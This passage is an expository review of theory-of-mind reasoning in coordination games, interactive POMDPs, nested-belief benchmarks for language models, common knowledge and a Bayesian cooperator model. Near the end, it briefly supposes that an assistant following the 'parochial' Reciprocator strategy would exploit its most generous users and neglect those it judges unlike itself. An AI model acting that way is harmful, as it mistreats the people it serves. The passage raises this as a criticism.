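To find the prediction for level κ, the player has to run through what a level-κ Ben would have learned by now. If κ is 2 or more, this involves another sum over the levels below κ, and so on down to 0-ToM. After each evening, the player updates its beliefs about the partner's level by Bayes' rule, as written out in *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*:

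new λ(κ) ∝ λ(κ) × P(what Ben did | he is at level κ)

For example, Ana may start by thinking that Ben is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1. She calculates that he would go to the Thai restaurant tonight with probability 0.8 at level 0 and 0.3 at level 1. If he goes there, her probability that he is at level 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. She also revises her estimates of how fast he learns, changing them most for the levels she finds most likely.

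Devaine and colleagues had players at levels 0 to 4 play each other for 512 rounds, and averaged the results over 500 runs. One of their two games was the "battle of the sexes", which has the same structure as Ana and Ben's dinner. Pairs of 0-ToM players and pairs of 1-ToM players failed to coordinate, and predicted each other correctly only half the time. Pairs with different levels did much better, and 1-ToM players with higher-level partners did best.

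This matches the table for Ana and Ben up to level 1. In the table, two 2-ToM players always miss, but here they did coordinate. Each wrongly assumed that the other was at level 0 or level 1. Over many rounds, one decided that its partner was at level 0 and the other that its partner was at level 1, and from then on they behaved like an unequal pair. Learning therefore helped them coordinate by making their beliefs about each other different, though no more accurate. Reasoning beyond level 2 brought no benefit in this game.

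The other game was hide-and-seek, in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding it. The deeper reasoner always beat the shallower one, although its advantage shrank as the gap in depth grew. When Devaine and colleagues simulated evolution with these payoffs, the deepest reasoners took over if agents played only hide-and-seek. If cooperation was common enough and games were long, the population settled into a mixture of levels 1 and 2.

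The simulation also included reinforcement learners, which repeat whatever actions were rewarded and don't model other players. These survived only where games were very short. This is some evidence that modeling a partner helps in long relationships, at least among the strategies tested. However, the simulation left out fairness and social norms, and its players defect at every level in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

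### When the world is uncertain too

Ana and Ben know where the restaurants are, but in many joint tasks, partners also have to learn about the world as they go, and each sees different parts of it. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends the standard single-agent planning model to this case.

The standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The agent can't see the state of the world directly, so it keeps a probability for every possible state. It revises these after each action and observation, and chooses actions that maximise its expected reward over time. Other people appear only as noise in how the world changes. An *interactive POMDP* puts them into the state itself. At level 0, the agent has beliefs about the physical states S. At level *l*, it has beliefs about combinations of a physical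 state and a model of the other agent:

IS(0) = S

IS(*l*) = S × M(*l* − 1)

Here M(*l* − 1) contains models of the other agent up to level *l* − 1. A model can be a full description of that agent's beliefs, preferences and abilities, or something as crude as "every action is equally likely".

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The payoff is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the prize door, and −1 for listening. A player who listens hears growls from the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door is better than listening only if the player is more than 90% sure where the tiger is, since at 90% the expected payoff of opening the other door is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as for listening. If the player starts with no idea, two growls from the left make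 it 97% sure that the tiger is on the left, which is enough to make opening the right-hand door better than listening.

With two players, the tiger moves to a random side whenever either of them opens a door. If the other player opened a door between the two growls, the first growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is, and the player is only 85% sure, which is too little. The player therefore needs to know whether the other has opened a door. Creaking doors give some indication, but otherwise the player has to consider what the other has heard and how sure that would make them.

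The agent's new belief in a physical state s′ and a model m′ of the other agent is proportional to:

Σ b(s, m) × P(a | m) × P(s′ | s, actions) × P(own observation | s′, actions) × P(m becomes m′)

The sum runs over the earlier states s, the earlier models m and the other agent's possible actions a. For each combination, the agent works out how likely the other agent was to take that action, how the world would have changed, and how well the result fits its own observations. The last term covers what the other agent would have observed and how its beliefs would have changed. If those beliefs are about the first agent, calculating this term requires running the whole update again one level down.

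The computation required grows quickly with the level of reasoning. If the agent considers M models at each level, planning at level *l* takes about as much work as solving M^*l* ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that makes 10 problems at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Adding people also adds computation, because the agent needs a model of each of them. At a table with three other people and ten possible models of each, there are 1,000 combinations to consider even if nobody thinks about anyone else. Solving even one ordinary POMDP over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, which in practice usually means that only small problems can be solved exactly. If the process continues indefinitely, no algorithm can solve every case.

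*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces part of this computation by tracking a random sample of nested beliefs at each level instead of all of them. The method does not reduce the number of possible plans the agent has to compare.

More computing power would not entirely remove the limit. An agent with unlimited depth would need to model a partner who is also modeling it, and this self-reference leads to an impossibility result much like the one for the halting problem (no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop). Any agent we can build has to stop at some level, and it may then fail to predict a partner who reasons at a deeper level.

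### What each added order gains

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij have run a series of simulations to measure the benefit of deeper theory of mind in different settings. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013) covers competition, using rock–paper–scissors, two five-move versions of it, and a bidding game that requires planning over five rounds. In all four games, first-order and second-order players clearly beat opponents who reasoned less deeply, but third-order reasoning added little. A player who chooses at random can't lose on average in any of these games, but can't exploit a predictable opponent either. The paper notes that the winner of a rock–paper–scissors programming contest in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponent's play while allowing that the opponent might be doing the same.

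The results for cooperation were less regular. In de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij's *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, two players must each move a token to a target square on a three-by-three grid. Only one player, the Sender, knows the targets. The Sender moves first and can communicate with the Receiver only through those moves, so the players have to invent a code. De Weerd and colleagues cite an experiment in which pairs of people succeeded in over 95% of trials when their tokens had the same shape. Senders usually moved to the Receiver's target, paused there, and then moved to their own.

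A zero-order Sender treats the Receiver like a coffee machine with unlabelled buttons, trying out messages and remembering what each one produces. This works if the Receiver's first guess is right. Suppose instead that the Sender's message is to move right, up, left and left, and the Receiver wrongly goes to square 6. The Sender concludes that this message sends the Receiver to square 6, while the Receiver concludes that it means any square but 6. If the Sender then repeats the message to mean square 6, the Receiver will go somewhere else.

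A first-order Receiver can do better by imagining itself as the Sender. If the pair already has a message that works for square 3, a Sender who wanted square 3 would have used it, so a new message probably means a different square. De Weerd and colleagues found that first-order and second-order reasoning can help players establish a code faster, but the benefit depends on the player's role, and in some cases pairs cooperated better when they reasoned at lower orders. Once a code works, both players have good reason to keep using it, and theory of mind probably has no further role. If other kinds of cooperation work this way, modeling a partner should matter most when the two have no established way of doing things.

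Trading is mixed-motive because both sides gain from a deal but each wants the larger share. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) reports that first-order traders made better trades, and second-order traders did better still because they considered the competing offers others might make. Returns diminished above second order.

| | First order | Second order | Beyond second order |
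|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive games (de Weerd and colleagues) | clear gain | clear gain | little gain |
| Inventing a code (de Weerd and colleagues) | can be faster | can be faster, depending on role | no general gain claimed |
| Trading (De Weerd and colleagues) | better trades | better again | diminishing returns |
| Battle of the sexes (Devaine and colleagues) | helps unless the partner is also first-order | coordinates with any partner | no gain |

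Across the simulations, agents fairly consistently benefit from two orders of theory of mind and gain little from a third. These results aren't fully independent evidence, though, because in each simulation the deeper reasoners faced others who also reasoned only a few levels deep.

### How deep people go

Camerer, Ho and Chong estimated that most players reason at level 2 or below in games played once. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, found a similar limit for repeated play. They had 26 people play 60 rounds of hide-and-seek against each of four computer opponents: one that chose at random with a bias, and k-ToM players at levels 0, 1 and 2. In one condition, participants thought they were playing against other people in the room. In the other, the same kinds of opponents controlled which of two slot machines paid out.

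When participants believed they faced people, they won slightly more rounds than they lost, finishing 1.8 ahead on average. With the slot machines, they finished 1.3 behind. The feedback was equally informative in both conditions, so the difference seems to come from whether participants were looking for a mind behind it. Some said afterwards that the hiders were responding to their choices, whereas the slot machines followed complex, predetermined sequences.

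The casino games always came second, so tiredness could explain part of the drop. But people did equally well in both conditions against the biased random opponent, where attention helped and mind-reading did not. In the social condition, 2-ToM best described most people's choices. It was about twice as common as 1-ToM, and almost nobody played like 3-ToM.

People do not always use the highest order of theory of mind they are capable of. *Socially smart software agents entice people to use higher order* notes that experiments had mostly found no spontaneous use of higher-order theory of mind in strategic games. Devaine and colleagues' result may differ because of their method. Their participants had 1.3 seconds for each choice, and success did not depend on working memory, so the study probably measured quick intuition more than deliberate reasoning.

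Grueneisen and colleagues found that six-year-olds, who have only just come to understand second-order beliefs, already use them to coordinate with one another in a situation much like Ana and Ben's dinner. Some second-order reasoning in conversation seems to come later. De Weerd and colleagues take an example from De Hoop and Krämer, in which a Dutch sentence with an unusual word order means that twice a girl went down the slide. Children accept that it may have been the same girl both times, but adults prefer to think of two girls, because a speaker who meant one girl would have used the usual word order and expected the listener to understand it that way. The adult reading depends on what the speaker thinks the listener will think, though adults rarely notice that they are reasoning about this.

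### Counting the minds in a question

Tests of language models usually measure depth by counting the minds mentioned in a question. Street, Siy and colleagues have already reported that language models perform as well as adults by this measure, on questions up to what they called sixth order.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this way of counting overstates the depth a question requires. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan watch someone put a cake in a cupboard, and all see each other watching. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" names four people, but anyone who remembers the cupboard can answer it.

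They propose counting events instead. A nested question contains a series of shorter ones: where Amy thinks the cake is, where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on. For each of these, we find the latest event in the story that determines the answer. The *effective order* of the full question is the number of different events. For the cake, one event determines the answers to all four questions, so the effective order is 1.

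A question with an effective order of 3 needs a more complicated story. Suppose a friend tells Ana and Ben together that he is inviting them to dinner at a Thai restaurant. Later the friend emails Ben that dinner has moved to an Italian restaurant, and Ana reads the email over Ben's shoulder without his noticing. Finally, the friend calls Ana alone and tells her that dinner has moved to a Mexican restaurant.

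| Question | Answer | Event that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Ana think dinner is? | Mexican | the call |
| Where does Ana think Ben thinks it is? | Italian | the email |
| Where does Ana think Ben thinks Ana thinks it is? | Thai | the joint invitation |

You et al. applied this measure to the deepest questions in three existing benchmarks. Of the 120 Hi-ToM questions labelled fourth-order, only three (2.5%) had an effective order of 4, and the average was 2.07. For 85% of these questions, the correct answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's actual location, so a model could answer correctly without following the whole chain. The problem was less severe in ToMi, an older benchmark, where 36.2% of second-order questions required both orders.

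The test used by Street, Siy et al. has a similar problem. Its "sixth-order" statements reach that order by counting the test-taker as one of the minds and counting every mental-state verb, even those that are not nested. You et al. found an average effective order of 2.00 at that level and never more than 3 anywhere in the test. They had a language model annotate these stories, so the exact figures are less certain than those for the other benchmarks. The adults answered the same questions, so the finding that models match people on this test still stands, but it doesn't show that either can reason to the sixth order.

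### Models on questions that need every layer

You and colleagues then built a benchmark, HOPTOM, in which every layer of a question depends on a different event. They planned who would know what before writing the stories, which involve secret observation, deception, late arrivals and honest mistakes. The benchmark has 1,000 such questions, from first to fifth order, and 800 control questions with shortcuts. In September 2026 they tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the questions without collapsed layers.

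| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, answering directly | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Four models, told to reason step by step | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Four models with HOPTRACE | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

GPT-6 Sol was the most accurate of the four models when answering directly, but its accuracy also fell from 92.0% at first order to 32.5% at fourth. The small rise at fifth order may be an artefact. The deepest layer of these questions always depends on one of the earliest events, so a model that names an early location will sometimes be right.

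People did even worse than the models, but the comparison is unfair to them. The 20 participants, from an online panel, read three stories and could not look back at them while answering. Still, under the same conditions, they got 41.7% of the fourth-order controls right, compared with 6.7% of the questions that really needed four layers. It seems people who do well on deeply nested questions often do so by finding a shortcut.

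When models answer incorrectly, they tend to have stopped reasoning too early. You et al. studied two smaller models whose internal workings can be inspected, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. The researchers then blocked each model's access to one paragraph of the story at a time. When a model had mistakenly answered a shorter question, blocking the paragraph that settled that question usually had the largest effect, and blocking the paragraph the model should have used had almost no effect. In the dinner story, a model making this mistake might answer "Italian" to the third question because it has worked out only what Ana thinks Ben thinks.

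HOPTRACE, the method in the third row, divides the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model reads the story once and writes a chronological list of records. Each record contains what happened, who learned of it, and who knew that they had learned of it. The program then takes each part of a nested question in turn and searches backwards for the latest record that answers it. For the third question about dinner, the program would skip the call because Ben didn't know about it, skip the email because Ben didn't know that Ana had read it, and stop at the joint invitation.

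The gain is largest for the deepest questions. At fifth order, HOPTRACE reached 81.0%, while the best rival method reached 42.5%. It also used about 4,200 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per story, compared with about 86,000 and 165,000 for two rival methods that query the model repeatedly. But at second order, it did no better than one of those rivals (67.0% against 67.5%). Ben's answer to the assistant involves a second-order belief, so for ordinary dinners HOPTRACE offers little benefit beyond using fewer tokens.

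The program applies the same rule that You and colleagues used to define the right answers so, as expected, it answered every question in a sample of 90 correctly when they gave it perfect records. With records written by the models it scored 73.1%, so the remaining mistakes on those questions came from how the models read the story. The hard part for the models was noting who saw whom, and a designer can check a list of such records more easily than a model's final answer.

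The low scores in the first row also depend heavily on how the models were allowed to answer. With extended thinking, they averaged 60.5% at fourth order without HOPTRACE and 83.2% with it. On the full-order questions, multiple choice made little difference to GPT-6 Sol's score but raised Claude Opus 5.5's from 35.2% to 89.2%. You et al. suggest that the options can give clues or let a model rule out wrong answers. Such a large jump also makes it hard to tell how much Claude had understood when it answered in its own words. So current models can often follow four layers if they have time to think, but their quick answers are unreliable even at two layers.

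All of these questions concern beliefs about plain facts, such as where an object is, so HOPTOM doesn't test whether models do better or worse with layers of wants.

### Using a belief and working one out

Unlike a story, which gives a language model all the evidence and a question to answer, a partner reacts to what the model does and provides no tidy record or question. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested language models in this situation by having them play hide-and-seek against computer opponents, including Devaine and colleagues' k-ToM players. Because the researchers had the opponents' code, they knew exactly what each opponent believed at every moment and how likely it was to make each choice.

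Bigger models did not play better. Over 50 rounds as seeker against a 2-ToM opponent, at one point per round, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost by about 5 points and the 72-billion-parameter version by 13. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model than the one in HOPTOM, improved by 9 points as hider when it had to write down the opponent's strategy and likely next move before choosing. The same instruction made no clear difference when it played as seeker.

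Xie and colleagues then separated two things that good play might require. First, they stopped GPT-5.4 at points in recorded games and asked what its opponent expected it to do next. Its answers were less accurate than always guessing "fifty-fifty" (mean squared error 0.027 versus 0.013). The constant guess is hard to beat because the opponents' expectations were typically about 11 percentage points away from even. GPT-5.4's answers were typically off by about 16 points, so they reflected patterns that weren't in the opponents' expectations.

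Across 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the best available action 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 96.3% of the time when it was told the actual belief. Beliefs shuffled from other points in the games did not help, so the improvement came from the content of the belief rather than its mere presence in the prompt. GPT-5.4 could also calculate an opponent's behaviour almost perfectly from the full rules. It could act on a belief and work out how beliefs change, but it couldn't infer the opponent's beliefs from the history of play.

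The test is small, with 54 decisions from six games, and in a game with two options, a very simple rule is enough to act on a correct belief. The opponent also gains by being hard to read, whereas a cooperative partner usually wants to be understood, which should make the inference easier. But Li and colleagues' negotiators had every reason to find the issue on which they agreed, and they mostly missed it, so willingness alone may not be enough.

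If a model's weak point is working out what people believe, making it reason to a greater depth is the wrong remedy, because each added level would depend on a bad first estimate. When Ben says that anything is fine, the assistant would probably learn more by asking him what he thinks Ana wants than by working through another level of what each of them might be thinking.

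## Shared knowledge as a substitute for endless nesting

A couple with dead phones would reason in circles if each tried to predict the other's predictions, so most couples wouldn't try. Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan argue that many well-known accounts of social interaction have the same circularity. In practice, people often avoid it by relying on something they openly share, such as an agreement, a habit or a landmark.

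### Knowing that everyone knows

A fact is *mutual knowledge* in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is *common knowledge* if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose the assistant books the Italian restaurant and texts Ana and Ben separately. Both know where dinner is, but neither knows that the other got a text, so Ana may worry that Ben is on his way to the Thai place. If the assistant instead posts the booking in a chat they both read, the location becomes common knowledge.

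The extra layers can matter even when nobody learns a new fact about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with an old puzzle about a barbecue. Some guests have sauce on their faces, and each guest can see every face but their own. The cook announces that at least one guest is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until every messy guest has wiped their face. If only Ana is messy, she sees only clean faces and wipes her own at the first ring. If Ana and Ben are both messy, neither moves at the first ring, because each sees someone else whom the cook might have meant. Ana then reasons that if her face were clean, Ben would have seen only clean faces and wiped his own. He didn't, so she must be messy too. Ben reasons the same way, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. With *k* messy guests, all of them wipe their faces at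 the *k*th ring.

Before the cook spoke, Ana and Ben could each see a messy face. But Ana thought her own face might be clean, in which case Ben would have seen no sauce, so she did not know whether he knew that anyone's face was messy. After the announcement, she knew that he knew, and she could not have worked out whether her own face was messy without this.

If E(p) means "everyone in the group knows p", common knowledge of p is the endless list

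E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))), …

Nobody can check an endless list, and even its beginning is long. For two people, the first line contains two statements ("Ana knows where dinner is" and "Ben knows where dinner is"), the second contains four, the third eight and the fourth sixteen, for a total of 30. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the first four lines for a guide with nine tourists contain more than 11,000 statements. A guide does not go through them all before telling the group to be back at the bus by five.

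### Getting the whole list from one event

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), showed how a few conditions can generate the whole list. They require a *basis*, meaning some state of affairs that is open to everyone involved. Suppose Ana and Ben agree over breakfast to meet at the Italian restaurant at seven. Their conversation makes the plan common knowledge if:

1. Each has reason to believe that the conversation took place.
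2. The conversation gives each of them reason to believe that both have reason to believe it took place.
3. The conversation gives each of them reason to believe that they will meet at the Italian restaurant at seven.

Lewis also assumed that the two reason alike and know that they do. Ana can then go as far up the list as she likes. The third condition leads her to expect to meet Ben at the Italian restaurant. The second gives her reason to think that Ben has the same evidence, and since he reasons as she does, he must expect to meet her there. He can work out that she expects it, she can work out that he can, and so on.

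Ana doesn't have to take any of these steps. Lewis wrote of "reason to believe" because the list contains conclusions people could draw if they needed to, and most people will stop after one or two. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what people share need not be true. If the restaurant has closed down, Ana and Ben will still both turn up at seven.

The second condition separates public events from events that many people happen to notice. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes residents who each see vandalism in their courtyard through a crack in the curtains but have no reason to think that the others have seen it.

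De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people treat public events as Lewis's account suggests. Participants read stories in which two characters knew about an event such as a car crash. In one version, the characters saw it in each other's presence. In another, one character learned privately that the other had seen it. In a third, each secretly knew that the other knew. Participants then rated how sure they were of statements with up to six levels of nesting, such as "Sally knows that Edward knows that Sally knows".

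After a public event, participants were 87.7% sure that the characters knew about it, 76.2% sure of statements with two levels of nesting, and 72.5% sure of statements with six. You and colleagues' stories showed that people lose track well before six levels when they have to follow who told whom, so these participants were probably not building each level on the one below. They seem to have noticed that the event was public and inferred the deeper levels from that. When asked about a belief whose statement was too long to follow, 63.3% of participants thought it justified after a public event, compared with 23.3% when one character had learned of the event in secret.

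That 23.3% is an error, and De Freitas and colleagues think it resembles the "curse of knowledge", in which people assume that everyone knows what they know. No finite number of layers of private knowledge adds up to common knowledge. If Ana texts "Italian at seven", Ben texts back "got it" and Ana replies "good", Ben knows one layer more than before, but Ana can't be sure that her last message arrived. In practice, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people in conversation settle for establishing things well enough for their current purposes, saying "yeah" when they understand and "what?" when they don't.

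A public signal can also coordinate behaviour without any reasoning about minds. Corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without thinking about what other corals know. So people's success at coordinating on public signals does not show that they represent common knowledge. De Freitas and colleagues' ratings are better evidence, since they show that people draw conclusions about minds from public events when asked to.

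### Focal points and conventions

Ana and Ben can't talk when their phones are dead, so they need a basis that already exists. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such cases in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his games, two people each name heads or tails and win a prize if they name the same side. In another, they have to meet in New York City without having arranged a time or place. According to the American Economic Association, people chose to wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such a solution a *focal point* because it stands out as the natural answer, even though others would work just as well.

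Suppose Ana and Ben had their first date at a pizzeria. Each values dinner there at 2 with the other and 0 alone, and the other payoffs are unchanged. If Ana expects Ben at either the pizzeria or his Italian restaurant, the pizzeria is her best choice when she thinks he is more likely than not to be there. The same holds for Ben if he expects her at either the pizzeria or the Thai restaurant. This doesn't yet determine where they will go, because each one's expectation depends on the other's. But both remember the date, each knows that the other remembers it, and no other restaurant stands out in the same way.

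In level-k reasoning, the date changes the starting point. If someone who doesn't think ahead goes to the pizzeria, the best reply is to go there too, and the best reply to that is the same. Ana and Ben now meet whatever their levels, even if their levels are equal. However, the pizzeria is worth only 4 to them combined, while either favourite would have been worth 5.

A focal point works only for people who share the background that makes it stand out. Anyone who knows New York might think of Grand Central, but only Ana and Ben would think of the pizzeria from their first date. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the first kind of background *communal* common ground and the second *personal*. It notes that chatbots have little of either, since they have no home town, profession or shared past with the people they talk to. An assistant that keeps records can acquire some personal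 common ground. But if nobody has mentioned the first date, it can't guess the pizzeria even from accurate inferences about Ana's and Ben's tastes, because the pizzeria is neither one's favourite.

If Ana and Ben go to the pizzeria every time their phones fail, going there becomes a *convention*. Lewis defines a convention as one of several workable solutions to a recurring coordination problem. Everyone follows it because they expect everyone else to, and this is common knowledge among them. Nobody gains by departing from it alone. Lewis thought languages rest on conventions. For example, English speakers call a dog "dog" and French speakers call it "chien", and either word works as long as the listener uses it too.

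Conventions let people coordinate while knowing very little about each other. A driver who keeps to the right needs to assume that oncoming drivers know the rule and want to avoid a crash, but doesn't need to know where they are going or why. But like taking turns, a convention doesn't help when something unexpected happens, such as the pizzeria burning down.

### Intending to do something together

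Meeting for dinner requires one matching choice from each person. Cooking it together requires many, and the cooks will have to change their plans as they go. The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed an account of the *shared intention* that holds such an activity together. Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, sets out its three conditions, which for Ana and Ben's dinner become:

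1. Ana intends that they cook dinner, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, and through plans that fit together.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

The first condition is not enough. If Ana plans a curry for tonight, Ben plans a lasagne, and neither will compromise, they both intend that the two of them cook dinner but do not share an intention. The second condition excludes this case. Ana and Ben can share an intention before they agree on a menu, though. On Bratman's view, a shared intention serves partly as a framework for bargaining, so they can argue over the menu while taking for granted that they will cook together.

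The second condition also requires nested thought, since Ana must have an intention about Ben's intention, and he must have one about hers. The third condition makes all of this common knowledge.

In joint attention, as *Shared intentionality* (Tomasello and Carpenter, 2007) describes it, two people attend to one thing at once, and both are aware that they share the experience. Infants begin to share attention this way before their first birthday. In one experiment the paper describes, an adult stopped partway through a task that required two participants. Children of 18 and 24 months tried to bring him back by communicating with him. Three chimpanzees raised by humans never did, and mostly tried to finish the task alone.

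Chimpanzees understand a good deal about what others intend and see. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello et al. (2005) concluded that this understanding does not by itself produce human cooperation, which also requires the ability to share intentions. In *Shared Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) requires each partner to have the goal of acting together, and both to know together that they share this goal. The partners then take on different roles. They may also make a commitment with an exchange as short as "Want to?" and "Sure", and either may then complain if the other drops out.

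Tomasello has often cited Bratman's definition, so the two do not present themselves as opponents, but they differ over how much nested thought people need before they can act together. In Bratman's account, partners already have intentions about each other's intentions. In Tomasello's, children share goals from about their first birthday, and recursive thinking is one of the abilities that humans developed to coordinate with partners. Butterfill argues that one cannot hold both views, because if acting together always required intentions about intentions, it could not explain how children come to understand minds.

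Two points soften this conflict. Bratman offered his conditions as sufficient for a shared intention, so people could perhaps share one by meeting less demanding conditions. Tomasello does not specify how many levels "knowing together" involves. If knowing together works like Lewis's basis, a one-year-old might be capable of it without representing any level beyond the first.

Butterfill also argues that adults don't always need intentions about intentions to act together. People who regularly meet for lunch at the same place only need to set a date, and they do the rest out of habit. Adults do have to keep track of each other's intentions when their aim is new, when circumstances are unusual, or when they hardly know each other. Small children often act jointly with unfamiliar people and for new purposes, so habit can't explain how they do it. Butterfill therefore describes a simpler kind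 of joint action, with shared goals but no shared intentions.

His list of exceptions is probably a good guide for an assistant too. The assistant can handle a couple's usual Friday booking by habit, but it needs to know more about what each of them intends when they plan a wedding.

### A cooperator that tracks what both have seen

Conventions and shared intentions help people who already want to cooperate, but in many situations one first has to find out whether the other person is willing. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated player, the *Bayesian Reciprocator*, that infers this willingness by inverse planning and uses shared observations to avoid endless nesting.

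The Reciprocator cares about its own payoff and also about other players' payoffs, to the extent that it believes they are like itself. If Ben is a Reciprocator and R stands for payoffs, his utility is

U(Ben) = R(Ben) + *b* × R(Ana)

where *b* is the probability he assigns to Ana's having the same kind of utility function. With more partners, he adds a term for each. Only the way people value others' welfare counts in this comparison, so it doesn't matter that Ana prefers Thai food.

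Suppose one of them can either pay 1 to give the other 3 or do nothing. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call these actions "give" and "keep". For Ben, giving is worth −1 + 3*b* and keeping is worth 0, so he gives if *b* is above one third. He starts with *b* = 0.5, so he gives to strangers. He divides the other half of his prior among the other types of player in the simulation. In the simplest case, these are selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and altruists, who always value everyone's payoff as much as their own.

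After each action, Ben updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new P(type) ∝ P(Ana's action | her type, the game, her beliefs about Ben) × old P(type)

Ana usually does whatever is best given her type, but sometimes she slips and does something else. The following table shows what Ben should believe about her if she slips 2% of the time.

| | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Ana acts | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
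| **Ana keeps** on the first move | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| **Ana keeps** after Ben kept | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| **Ana gives** on the first move | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| **Ana gives** after Ben kept | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Ana keeps in both the second and third rows, but Ben should draw different conclusions. If she keeps on the first move, she is almost certainly selfish, because a Reciprocator or an altruist would have given. After Ben has kept, however, a Reciprocator would also keep, because his action made him look selfish to her. Ben can tell justified withholding from selfishness only if he considers what Ana believes about him.

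This matters most after an accident. Suppose Ben meant to give but kept by mistake, and Ana keeps in return. Ben now thinks there is a 66% chance that she is a Reciprocator, so he gives on his next turn. Ana's probability that Ben is a Reciprocator had fallen to 4%, but his gift brings it back to 50%, so she gives too. Each of them has missed one gift because of the mistake. If Ben had ignored her beliefs, he would have put the chance that she was selfish at 94%, and neither would have given again except by accident.

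Ben therefore needs to know what Ana believes about him, which brings back the regress. Interactive POMDPs use nested models here, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a single calculation. Ben works out what an outsider who had seen exactly what he and Ana have both seen would believe about him, and he uses the answer as Ana's belief. Ana gets the same answer from her side because she starts from the same shared observations, so neither has to reason about another level of beliefs.

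With more people, a player keeps one set of beliefs for each group that has witnessed something together. An audience at *Hamlet* does something similar when Polonius hides behind the wall hanging, because Gertrude knows he is there and Hamlet does not. If everyone sees everything, one set of beliefs is enough for the whole group. In the worst case, every combination of people has seen something different, and the number of sets doubles with each additional person, reaching 1,024 for ten people. The method therefore takes little computation only when events are mostly public or mostly confined to pairs.

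### Whether it survives against selfish players

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in simulated evolution. Ten players met in pairs or threes, and others were more likely to copy the types of players with higher payoffs. No two games were alike. On its turn, a player could do nothing or choose an option that lowered its own payoff and raised others' payoffs by random amounts. Strategies like tit-for-tat can't play these games, because no option is labeled "cooperate" or "defect".

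When the same players met for three rounds or more and slips made up 2.5% of actions, Reciprocators became the most common type. In shorter encounters, selfish players won because other players had too little time to identify them and stop giving. Over nine rounds, Reciprocators beat selfish players as long as slips made up less than 30% of actions.

Reciprocators also did well when players never met twice but could watch each other's games, because they could judge a stranger by how that stranger had treated others. In this setting they withstood mistakes in carrying out more than 20% of actions, but selfish players took over once players misperceived 7.5% of actions.

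The Reciprocator avoids endless nesting by assuming common knowledge, so it does worse when that assumption is wrong. When Ben slips in public, everyone sees the same slip and their beliefs about him stay aligned. But suppose Ana alone misperceives a gift from Ben as a refusal. She stops giving to him, and to the others she seems to be mistreating a cooperator, so they start to withhold from her. Each player assumes the others saw what it saw, and none of them can discover that this is false.

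In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Reciprocator could compete directly with tit-for-tat and other well-known rules, which stopped sustaining cooperation once slips exceeded 10%. The Reciprocator still came out ahead at two to three times that rate. Simple rules forgive always, never or at a fixed rate, while the Reciprocator forgives a single lapse more readily after a long record of good behaviour.

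This is good evidence that a partner model can help cooperation, because the alternatives were simple rules that evolve easily. But the Reciprocator's prior covered exactly the types of player in the tournament, an advantage no one has in real life. The selfish players in the varied games also chose whatever brought the most immediate reward, so none of them cooperated at first in order to cheat later. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a player can't fake the Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. That is true of a player who keeps up the behaviour forever, but less true of one who keeps it up only until the reward for cheating is large enough.

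The Reciprocator also values only those it takes to be its own kind, which is why Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator". In the last row of the table, Ana gives even after Ben has kept. This makes him 94% sure that she is an altruist, and giving to her is now worth −1 + 3 × 0.04 = −0.88 to him, so her generosity leads him to stop giving to her. This strategy may win in evolution, but an assistant that followed it would take advantage of its kindest users and neglect anyone whose values it failed to recognise as its own.

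### Language models choosing a word together

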